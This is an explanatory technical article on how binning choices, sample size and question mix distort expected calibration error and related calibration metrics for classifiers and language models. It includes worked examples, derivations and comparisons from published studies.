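# How question mix and binning distort calibration scores

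## Confidence, calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is how closely the probabilities that a person or machine assigns to predictions match how often those predictions come true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days to which she gave an 80% chance of rain, and a language model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration matters whenever someone acts on these probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of a hospital where a doctor takes over when a diagnostic network has low confidence, which works only if the network is often wrong when its confidence is low.

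Calibration is a property of a group of predictions. As Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a single prediction made with confidence 0.7 is either right or wrong, so its error is 0.3 or 0.7 however good the forecaster is. But ten such predictions are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

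Machine-learning papers use the word "calibration" for two different targets. In one, the model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, and the outcome is whether the answer is correct. An image classifier, for instance, assigns a probability to each possible label, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. A language model can also write its confidence as a number in its response, which researchers call verbalized confidence.

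In the other setting, somebody chooses a yes-or-no question beforehand, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or whether a patient has the disease, and the number is the probability of a yes. A probability of 0.1 is then a fairly firm no rather than a sign of doubt. Guo and colleagues use both settings in the same paper and distinguish them in a footnote that is easy to miss.

One can translate a rain forecast of 0.2 into the answer "no rain" with confidence 0.8, but the translation can hide errors. Suppose a forecaster says 0.2 on ten days and it rains on three of them, then says 0.8 on ten other days and it rains on nine. Rain came ten percentage points more often than forecast both times. If we score the same forecasts as answers, "no rain" was right seven times out of ten and "rain" was right nine times out of ten, for a total of 16 out of 20, or 80%. That matches the stated confidence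 of 0.8, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated about being right despite being miscalibrated about rain. Lane notes more generally that checking only the top answer lets errors on different classes cancel, while checking each class separately does not.

### From the definition to a score

Write $C$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, with $Y = 1$ if the answer is correct (or the event occurs) and $Y = 0$ if not. Perfect calibration means that $P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c$ at every confidence $c$ that the model uses. The true calibration error is the average distance from this ideal over the whole population of items, an item being one question or case that receives a prediction:

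$$\text{true calibration error} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,P(Y = 1 \mid C) - C\,\bigr|$$

Nobody can compute this exactly from a finite test set. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and if the value 0.8137 turns up once in the data, the accuracy observed at 0.8137 is either 0 or 1. The usual way out is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence and to compare averages within each bin. Let $n_b$ be the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ the total number, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of the bin's predictions that were right, and $\text{conf}_b$ their mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then

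$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

When a model gives the probability of an event, ECE compares that probability with the share of items on which the event occurred, instead of with accuracy. In both cases, ECE estimates the true calibration error from one sample and one set of bins. The word "expected" obscures this, so the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers "estimated calibration error".

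A close relative, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so RMS calibration error is never smaller than ECE computed with the same bins. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on making image classifiers robust, computes the RMS error with bins of 100 predictions each. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 proof problems in theoretical computer science, also reports it, following Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-level questions. An RMS figure from one paper and an ECE from another are different quantities, even though both are called "calibration error".

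Unlike these two measures, overconfidence has a sign. It is mean confidence minus accuracy over all the items, so it needs no bins. It is positive if confidence is too high on average and negative if it is too low (underconfidence). Errors in opposite directions cancel, so its absolute value can never exceed the ECE of the same predictions, and the two are equal only if no bins err in opposite directions. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of 25 models, reports both. The model d3-ultra has an ECE of 10.3 percentage points and overconfidence of +8.1, so most of its error comes from confidence that is too high. The model liquamen has an ECE of 8.1 and overconfidence of +1.2, so its errors are nearly as large but run in both directions. Some of the cancelling may happen between languages, since each figure is a mean over 14 of them.

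### Twenty predictions by hand

Suppose a model answers twenty multiple-choice questions with four options each and gives a confidence for each answer. The table groups the answers by confidence into five bins of equal width and marks the wrong ones with ×. The bin from 0 to 0.2 is empty and is omitted.

| Bin | Confidences | Right | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Share of items | Contribution to ECE |
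|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.25×, 0.30, 0.30×, 0.35 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.45×, 0.50, 0.50×, 0.55 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.65, 0.70×, 0.70, 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.85, 0.85×, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90×, 0.90×, 0.95, 0.95 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.90 | +0.275 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| All | | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.06 | 1.0 | **0.16** |

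Each bin contributes the size of its gap times its share of the items, and the contributions add up to an ECE of 0.16. The RMS version squares the gaps before weighting them: 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.0756 ≈ 0.0388, and the square root is about 0.197. Overconfidence is only 0.06 because confidence is above accuracy in the top bin and below it in the lowest, so the two gaps partly cancel.

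A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin in the same table against its mean confidence, here at the points (0.30, 0.50), (0.50, 0.50), (0.70, 0.75) and (0.90, 0.625). It also includes a diagonal line, where the points of a perfectly calibrated model would lie. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram therefore shows where on the confidence scale the model errs and in which direction, information that is lost in ECE.

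As Guo and colleagues note, a reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents. In the example, the last point represents eight answers and each of the others represents four. Some papers plot each point at the middle of its bin, but Lane recommends using the bin's mean confidence instead, since the predictions in a bin may cluster near one end.

The table also shows why calibration is not accuracy. If we keep all twenty answers but replace every confidence with 0.60, all the items fall into a single bin whose accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.60, and ECE drops from 0.16 to zero. The model still gets eight questions wrong, and it is less useful because its confidence no longer helps identify which eight. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) illustrates the same point with a classifier that labels every image "cat" with confidence 0.7, which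 has an ECE of zero on a set where seven out of ten images are cats.

Accuracy can also rise while calibration gets worse. If the model, with the original confidences, had correctly answered the two questions it missed in the lowest bin, accuracy would rise from 0.60 to 0.70. But the lowest bin would then have four right answers out of four at a mean confidence of 0.30, a gap of 0.70, and ECE would climb to 0.26. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) found a similar split among 15 frontier language models, where the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. It used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, which does not measure calibration alone.

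### From rain forecasts to language models

The comparison of stated probabilities with observed frequencies comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) sorted 85 forecasts of rain into five classes by stated probability and listed the observed frequency of rain for each class. His table presents the same information as a reliability diagram. Rain followed only about half of the forecasts in the top class (0.80 to 1.00), and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He added that a good match would not by itself make forecasts useful, and that one also has to know how often the forecaster uses the extreme classes. The same objection applies to the model that assigns 0.60 to everything.

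According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the US National Weather Service began issuing probabilities of precipitation to the public nationwide in 1965, which gave researchers very large sets of forecasts to check. Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that weather forecasters can state such probabilities reliably.

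ECE is much more recent. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced it in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), using ten bins, along with the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (0.275 in the example above). They gave the same definitions in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), which later authors usually cite. Both papers deal with yes/no events, so they measure the fraction of positive cases in each bin rather than the fraction of correct answers.

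Guo and colleagues applied the measure to whether a network's answers were correct and made it standard in deep learning. Using 15 bins, they found mainly that modern neural networks were more accurate but worse calibrated than older ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, against 4.85% for a five-layer LeNet, a less accurate design from the 1990s. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data before turning them into probabilities, reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%. It did so without changing any of the network's answers, which shows that calibration can change independently of accuracy.

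Lane counts about ten new calibration metrics a year since that paper and describes 82 in all. ECE is still the most common calibration measure in the deep-learning literature, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

*MSQA*, a language-model benchmark from July 2026, is typical of how ECE is now used. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 1,064 short factual questions about local culture, in 11 language groups, and computed ECE with ten equal-width bins. GPT-5.2-high had the lowest ECE they discuss, 34.1 percentage points, while Gemini-3.1-Pro had 39.1 and Qwen3-Next 68.2. These figures are far higher than the 4 to 10% that Guo and colleagues found typical of their image and text classifiers. Most models were severely overconfident, with accuracy between 20% and 50% even among answers with a stated confidence above 90%.

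Chen and colleagues report an ECE of 39.1 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, which answered 67.9% of the questions correctly. A model with that accuracy that claimed 100% confidence every time would have an ECE of 32.1, the highest that overconfidence alone can produce. The reported ECE is higher, so either part of the error is underconfidence or the ECE and accuracy figures are based on different sets of answers, and the ECE alone doesn't show which.

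A high ECE does not show how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the test, because four features of an evaluation can change ECE while the model stays the same. The choice of bins determines which predictions are averaged together, and so which errors cancel out within each bin. Sample size matters because, with few predictions in a bin, chance alone pulls accuracy away from confidence. ECE counts every gap as positive, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually score above zero. The base rate, meaning the share of items on which the event occurs, can make ECE small for a forecaster with no skill. If the event happens on 1% of items, always predicting 1% gives a low ECE. Question difficulty matters because a model whose confidence does not fall as fast as its accuracy when questions get harder will look more overconfident on a hard set than on an easy one.

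## How the choice of bins changes the score

The formula for ECE does not specify the bins, and researchers choose them differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, while Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) used 50 in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* for models that label every pixel of an image.

Computing the score requires at least four decisions. The first is how many bins to use. The second is whether the bins have equal width, so that each covers the same stretch of the confidence scale, or equal mass, so that each holds the same number of items. The third is how to assign confidences that lie exactly on an edge and, with equal-mass bins, items tied at the same confidence. The fourth is whether to average the absolute gaps, as in ECE, or the squared gaps, as in RMS calibration error.

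The table applies some of these choices to the twenty predictions from the previous section. The answers and confidences are the same in every row.

| Bins | ECE | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One bin | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Five of equal width | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Ten of equal width, edge values go in the lower bin | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Ten of equal width, edge values go in the upper bin | 0.245 | 0.27 |
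| Five of equal mass, right answers first among ties | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Five of equal mass, wrong answers first among ties | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| One bin for each distinct confidence | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The two rows with ten bins differ only because 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 lie on bin edges. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) defines its bins to include the upper edge but not the lower, which groups 0.30 with 0.25. The opposite convention groups it with 0.35. In this example the switch raises ECE and lowers the RMS error. The first convention also assigns a confidence of exactly 0 to no bin, so an implementation that follows it literally drops such items from the sum.

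The scores in the equal-mass rows differ because four answers are tied at 0.90 and each bin holds four items, so two of the tied answers go in the fourth bin and two in the fifth. The order of the data file determines which two go in each. The scores would usually be closer together with a few thousand predictions instead of twenty.

### Merging bins never raises ECE

Let $c_i$ be the confidence of item $i$ and $y_i$ its outcome, 1 or 0. For each bin, add up the signed errors:

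$$D_b = \sum_{i \in b} (c_i - y_i)$$

This equals the number of items in the bin times the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so ECE is simply

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b |D_b|$$

If we merge bins 1 and 2, the merged bin has the signed error $D_1 + D_2$ and all the other bins stay as they were. By the triangle inequality,

$$|D_1 + D_2| \le |D_1| + |D_2|$$

so ECE cannot rise. It stays the same if the two errors have the same sign or one of them is zero. If they have opposite signs, ECE falls by twice the smaller of the two, divided by $N$.

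Merging all the bins into one gives an ECE of |mean confidence − accuracy|, the absolute value of overconfidence, which is the lowest ECE any set of bins can give on the same data. Putting every item in its own bin gives the highest, the average of $|c_i - y_i|$. For the twenty predictions these limits are 0.06 and 0.425. The upper limit is useless as a measure of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model that always reports 0.7 would get 0.42.

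Merging never raises RMS calibration error either, since the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares.

The inequality applies only when one set of bins subdivides the other. Using 20 equal-width bins instead of 10 splits each bin in half, so it can't lower ECE. With 15 bins, some bins straddle the edges of the original 10, so going from 10 to 15 can raise or lower ECE.

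### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with confidence 0.62 and gets 72 right, then answers another 100 with confidence 0.68 and gets 58 right. It is ten percentage points underconfident on the first group and ten points overconfident on the second. With ten equal-width bins, all 200 answers fall between 0.6 and 0.7, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so ECE is zero. With twenty bins, an edge at 0.65 separates the two groups, and ECE is 0.10.

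*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which 450 predictions at 0.52 are all wrong and 550 at 0.58 are all right. The ECE is 0.003 with ten bins, which put both groups in the same bin, but 0.465 if the groups are in separate bins.

These models use two confidence values each, so giving each value its own bin reveals the hidden error. That is impossible for a model whose confidence varies continuously. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that for such models, the binned error measured with unlimited data is never larger than the true calibration error and can be far smaller. Splitting the bins further gives a closer lower bound, but no finite number of bins guarantees a good one.

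Their proof constructs a worst case for any given set of bins. All the confidences lie very close to 0.5. Within each bin, answers in roughly the lower half of the confidence range are always right, and those in the upper half are always wrong. They choose the dividing point so that the bin's accuracy equals its mean confidence, which makes the binned error zero. But at any exact confidence the model is either always right or always wrong, so its true error is almost 0.5.

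No real model is likely to behave like this. If accuracy changes gradually with confidence, narrow bins hide little miscalibration. But Kumar and colleagues point out that one cannot verify from a finite sample that the change is gradual.

They also tested for the effect on a VGG16 network that classified 64.3% of images correctly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They recalibrated the network on 20,000 images with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the confidences, chose equal-mass bins using another 5,000, and measured the error on the remaining 25,000. The RMS error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as large with more bins. The error also increased when they used absolute gaps and when they used equal-width bins. On the smaller CIFAR-10 image set, the same checks with absolute gaps were inconclusive because the error bars were too wide. Part of any such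 increase can also be due to chance, since finer bins hold fewer items.

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues change the model's output by replacing each recalibrated confidence with the average for its bin. The model then has a limited set of possible confidences, and one can estimate the error at each.

### Equal width or equal mass

Nixon and colleagues noted that image classifiers give most of their answers a confidence near 1, so one or two equal-width bins typically determine most of ECE. They proposed adaptive calibration error, which uses equal-mass bins and scores each class separately.

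One paper compared the two kinds of bins by ranking recalibration methods for a network trained on CIFAR-10, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins in turn, and measuring how well the rankings agreed. On the agreement scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Averaged over several variants of the score, agreement was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. Rankings based on squared gaps agreed less than those based on absolute gaps (0.43 against 0.54), although the paper recommends squared gaps on other grounds.

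The kind of bin also affected which method appeared best. Temperature scaling ranked first of eight methods under ordinary ECE, but fifth when equal-mass bins replaced equal-width ones and nothing else changed.

This is good evidence that the choice of bins can determine which method scores best when the methods are close. All eight methods recalibrate the same network, so their errors are probably small and similar, and a slight shift in the scores is enough to reorder them. It is weaker evidence that equal-mass bins are more accurate, because a stable ranking can be consistently wrong and Nixon and colleagues did not know the true errors. They also acknowledged that an equal-mass bin must cover a wide range where predictions are sparse, and wide bins let opposite errors cancel.

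Some recent papers on language models nevertheless use equal-mass bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses them because a good model rarely has a confidence below 0.25 on four-option questions, which leaves the lowest equal-width bins nearly empty. It sets the number of bins with Sturges' rule, $\log_2 N + 1$ rounded up, which gives 11 bins for its 1,000 items. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) instead chooses the number of bins from the data, using a method from Roelofs and colleagues that adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

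### Models that state round numbers

A language model that writes out its confidence as a number tends to use very few different values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) measured this in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They had two models from 2025, Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classify texts from four datasets and give a confidence from 0 to 100. The datasets had between 872 and 8,604 items each. Two contained movie reviews, one contained questions to sort by topic, and one contained shopping queries paired with products.

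On SST-2, the smaller set of reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. It gave more than half of its answers a confidence of 95. It never used more than 12 values on any dataset. Averaged over the four datasets, the five most common values accounted for 92% of its answers, compared with 96% for Claude. Confidence was still concentrated on a few values when the models reasoned before answering. A scale from 0 to 9 concentrated it further, and Qwen gave most of its answers on SST-2 an 8 or 9.

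When a model gives mostly a few confidence values, most equal-width bins are empty, and the score depends on which of those values share a bin. For example, a model might mainly give confidences of 90%, 95% and 100%. With ten bins that include their upper edges, 95% and 100% share a bin and 90% falls in the one below. If the ten bins include their lower edges instead, all three values share the top bin. With twenty bins that include their upper edges, each value has its own bin.

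*Rescaling confidence* (2026) recomputed ECE for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with six bin counts from 5 to 50. The scores with 10 and 20 bins differed by up to about 13%, roughly the difference between 0.100 and 0.113.

Equal-mass bins have a worse problem, because they have to split items with the same confidence. Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 0.95 and 475 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that value. If each bin holds 100 items, these answers fill five bins. If the 25 wrong answers happen to come first in the file, the first bin has an accuracy of 0.75 and the other four have an accuracy of 1. The average gap is then 0.08 instead of zero. A random order gives a smaller error, but rarely none. Software can keep tied items together, but then the bins no longer have equal mass.

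The simplest solution is to give each stated confidence its own bin. Errors at different confidences then cannot cancel, which removes the problem that Kumar and colleagues found with continuous confidences. If a model only uses multiples of five, twenty equal-width bins that include their upper edges already separate all values above 0, and adding more bins does not change the score.

Tied confidence values can also distort measures that don't use bins. Merdjanovska and colleagues studied the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are discarded. A model that uses eight confidence values has only a few real points on this curve. Many researchers join them with straight lines, which assumes that discarding tied answers a few at a time would improve accuracy steadily. Merdjanovska and colleagues argue for steps instead, and the change reversed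 some of their results. One method asks Qwen the same question four times and uses the share of the most common answer as its confidence. It fell from first to last of five methods, as the area under its curve dropped from 0.808 to 0.683. A method that uses the probability the model assigns to the label, which varies continuously, stayed at 0.723.

Few values also mean few usable thresholds. On SST-2, discarding 23.6% of Qwen's answers left an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next possible threshold discarded 39.7% to get above 98%. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore averaged over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. This gave at least 630 distinct confidences per dataset, and reaching 98% then required discarding only 28.1% of answers. Average ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the finer confidences made the model more useful without noticeably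 improving its calibration by this measure.

### Studies that varied the bins

Several recent papers recomputed their main results with other bins, and their conclusions held. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, compared the calibration of language models in English and 14 other languages on the same multiple-choice questions. For two of the models, they report ECE in percentage points with five bin counts:

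| Model and language | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins | 25 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, English | 3.21 | 4.61 | 5.04 | 5.58 | 6.07 |
| LLaMA-3, other languages | 17.87 | 23.12 | 23.27 | 22.83 | 23.13 |
| Aya, English | 19.90 | 20.66 | 20.34 | 21.72 | 21.34 |
| Aya, other languages | 25.93 | 26.77 | 27.45 | 28.26 | 28.27 |

Both models are better calibrated in English with every number of bins. The size of the difference is less certain, because LLaMA-3's error in other languages is 5.6 times its error in English with five bins but 3.8 times with 25. LLaMA-3's error in other languages also falls from 23.12 with 10 bins to 22.83 with 20, which the merging inequality rules out if the predictions and the averaging are the same. This discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with English.

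Kirscher and colleagues found that ECE changed only marginally between 20 and 50 bins, and the ranking of their calibration methods was stable. A variant that gives every non-empty bin the same weight was more sensitive to the number of bins, because bins with very few pixels count as much as bins with many. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of classifiers for clinical conditions, overall ECE changed moderately between 5 and 50 bins, while the error on positive cases stayed well above the error on negative ones throughout.

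Choosing equal-width or equal-mass bins can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured ECE at successive steps of a model's reasoning. ECE rose by 0.126 from the first step to the eighth with equal-width bins and by 0.162 with equal-mass bins, more than doubling in both cases. Few reasoning chains reached eight steps, so the values for the last steps are imprecise.

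These checks show that a large difference in calibration usually survives a reasonable change of bins. They probably overstate how often this happens, since researchers who check their own main result have more reason to publish the check if the result survives.

### When the bins matter little

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level it uses, its signed errors are all positive or zero, so they can't cancel. The merging inequality then implies that every set of bins gives exactly the same ECE, as long as items with the same confidence stay together. The same is true if the model is underconfident at every level. In real data, chance will usually reverse the sign of a few small gaps, but the choice of bins should have little effect on the ECE of a model that is severely overconfident across the whole scale.

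Comparing ECE with overconfidence shows how much merging bins could lower ECE. For the two models from the multilingual benchmark in the previous section, the drop could be at most 2.2 points for d3-ultra (from 10.3 to 8.1) and 6.9 points for liquamen (from 8.1 to 1.2). This comparison doesn't cover finer bins, which could reveal errors that cancel within the original bins.

The choice of bins also matters less when each bin holds many items. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* reports that other rules for the number of bins led to the same conclusions with 500 items or more. That threshold comes from one set of experiments, and even above it, the choice of bins could change the result of a comparison between two models with nearly equal errors.

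*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows that changing the bins can shrink a small difference between two methods. It compared a model's published confidences with two recalibrated versions on 1,065 items, one using temperature scaling and the other isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. The average ECE of the published confidences ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 across five sets of bins, and both recalibrated versions were clearly better under all five. Temperature scaling also beat isotonic regression every time, but its lead was 0.035 with ten equal-width bins and 0.014 with ten equal-mass bins.

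## Why small samples make calibrated models look miscalibrated

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with confidence 0.8. On average eight are right, but the count is exactly eight only about 30% of the time. Seven right answers and nine right answers both give a gap of 0.1, because ECE uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence. Over many such sets of ten, accuracy averages 0.8 but the gap averages 0.097, so chance variation alone makes the model look miscalibrated.

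### The size of the bias

Let $p$ be the confidence in a bin and $n_b$ the number of items in it. If the model is perfectly calibrated, each answer is right with probability $p$, so the bin's accuracy varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_b}$. Unless the bin is very small, this variation is roughly normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ (about 0.8) times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore

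$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{acc}_b - p| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n_b}}$$

Weighting each bin by its share of the items and adding up gives the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \sqrt{\frac{2\,n_b\,p_b(1-p_b)}{\pi}}$$

*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a paper on fitting scientific simulators to data, derives this formula and gives the rule of thumb that $n_b p$ and $n_b(1-p)$ should both be at least 5. The formula is often close even below that threshold. For the ten answers above, it gives 0.101 instead of 0.097.

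The table shows the formula's results for a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 0.8, with the same number of items in each bin.

| Items | Expected ECE, 10 bins | Expected ECE, 20 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 2,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

Quadrupling the number of items halves the expected ECE, and doubling the number of bins raises it by 41%. The expected gap also depends on the model's confidence, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at 0.5 and falls towards zero at both ends. The expected gap at a confidence of 0.99 is a quarter of the gap at 0.8. If two perfectly calibrated models answer the same questions, the one that is nearly certain of most answers will usually get the lower ECE.

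In a 1,000-case test in the simulator paper, the observed ECE rose from 0.025 with 5 bins to 0.059 with 50. The expected ECE under perfect calibration rose from 0.019 to 0.056, so chance alone could explain almost all of the score.

The bias shrinks as real miscalibration grows, because a large true gap rarely changes sign by chance. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) gives the formula for this case. For a bin of 20 items with a confidence of 0.8, it works out as follows:

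| True accuracy | True gap | Expected observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The bias is therefore negligible for the language models in MSQA, which have ECEs of 34 percentage points or more on 1,064 questions. It matters most for well-calibrated models and for attempts to improve their calibration. In the table, recalibration that removes a true gap of 0.10 lowers the expected observed gap by only about 0.05. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) also found in simulations that ECE depended more on the amount of data when the model was better calibrated, which makes measured improvements unreliable.

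### Small subsets look worse

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 questions, 200 of which are about dangerous chemicals. A model is perfectly calibrated on both the full set and the subset, with confidences around 0.8. With ten bins, its expected ECE is 0.023 on the full set and 0.071 on the subset. Someone who compares the two scores would wrongly conclude that the model's confidence is three times less reliable on the chemical questions, where errors are most dangerous.

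*The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, measured the effect of sample size alone. It drew 100 random subsets at each of several sizes from the 771 items of WinoBias, a test of how models link pronouns to occupations. Mean ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500. The drop is modest because the model was badly miscalibrated to begin with. The standard deviation of the scores fell much more, from 0.038 to 0.008, but the second figure understates how much independent samples would vary, since two random subsets of 500 share about two thirds of their items.

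Picking the worst of several groups adds to the bias. If a perfectly calibrated model answers ten groups of 200 questions like those above, each group has an expected ECE of 0.071, but the highest of the ten will be around 0.10. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns of this for agents scored separately at each stage of a task, where few runs reach the late stages. Dropping the small groups doesn't help, because it leaves the late stages unmeasured. The merging inequality from the previous section also implies that, even without noise, the average ECE of the groups can't be lower than the ECE of the full set with the same bins.

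### Simulations with a known true error

The bias is hard to measure on a real model because nobody knows the model's true calibration error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) used simulated models instead. They fitted two curves to the outputs of each of ten image classifiers, one for how often each confidence occurs and one for the accuracy at each confidence. Together, the two curves determine the simulated model's true error. They then drew artificial test sets from the curves, averaged the measured calibration error over 1,000 of them, and subtracted the true error to get the bias. They used squared gaps throughout, so their scores are RMS calibration errors.

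The bias was generally largest for perfectly calibrated models. The bias could also be negative, because errors in opposite directions cancel within wide bins. The number of bins that minimized the bias grew with the sample size.

Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three image datasets. The simulator paper found the opposite for perfectly calibrated models, probably because of the squared gaps. Under perfect calibration, a bin adds $p(1-p)/N$ to the squared score on average, however few items it holds. Confident classifiers leave many equal-width bins in the middle of the scale nearly empty, and each of these adds as much noise as a full one. With absolute gaps, a bin's contribution grows with the square root of its size, so nearly empty bins add little. Equal-mass bins are therefore a safer choice for RMS calibration error than for ECE.

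Roelofs and colleagues also proposed the monotonic sweep, the rule from the previous section that adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Here the bins have equal mass. They reasoned that a sensible model should be more accurate when it is more confident, so a drop in accuracy between bins is probably noise. On the simulated classifiers, the average size of the sweep's bias was about a third lower than that of the best alternative, a debiased estimator. For perfectly calibrated models the debiased estimator did better, because the sweep chose too many bins.

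These differences changed which recalibration method looked best. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues chose among histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin), temperature scaling and isotonic regression. When they used the standard score with 15 equal-width bins, they chose the method with the lowest estimated true error for three classifiers. When they used the sweep, they did so for seven. This comparison may favor the sweep, because the true errors were estimated from fitted curves in which accuracy always rises with confidence, which the sweep also assumes.

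Neither score can detect slight miscalibration in a small test. In another simulation, with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 items to detect an error of 2 percentage points reliably. With fewer than 500 items, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) gives an example with 32,768 items in which it was still very hard to tell perfectly calibrated synthetic data from miscalibrated data by their ECE.

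### Subtracting the noise

If we square the gaps, we can estimate the noise in each bin and subtract it. Meteorologists proposed such an estimator in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues analysed how much data it saves. It has four steps:

1. Square the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin. On average, the result is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed accuracy.
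2. Estimate that variance as $\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)/(n_b-1)$. Dividing by $n_b - 1$ instead of $n_b$ makes the estimate correct on average.
3. Subtract the variance from the squared gap.
4. Weight each bin by its share of the items and add up.

$$\widehat{\text{error}^2} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

Among the twenty predictions from the first section, the top bin has eight items, an accuracy of 0.625 and a gap of 0.275. Its squared gap is 0.076 and the estimated noise is 0.234/7 ≈ 0.033, which leaves 0.042. In each of the other bins, which have four items, the estimated noise is larger than the squared gap. The weighted total is −0.020, compared with +0.039 before the correction. A true squared error cannot be negative, so the estimate means there is no evidence of miscalibration beyond what chance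 would produce. Many researchers would report it as zero, but anyone averaging over several test sets should keep the negative values, since removing them brings the bias back.

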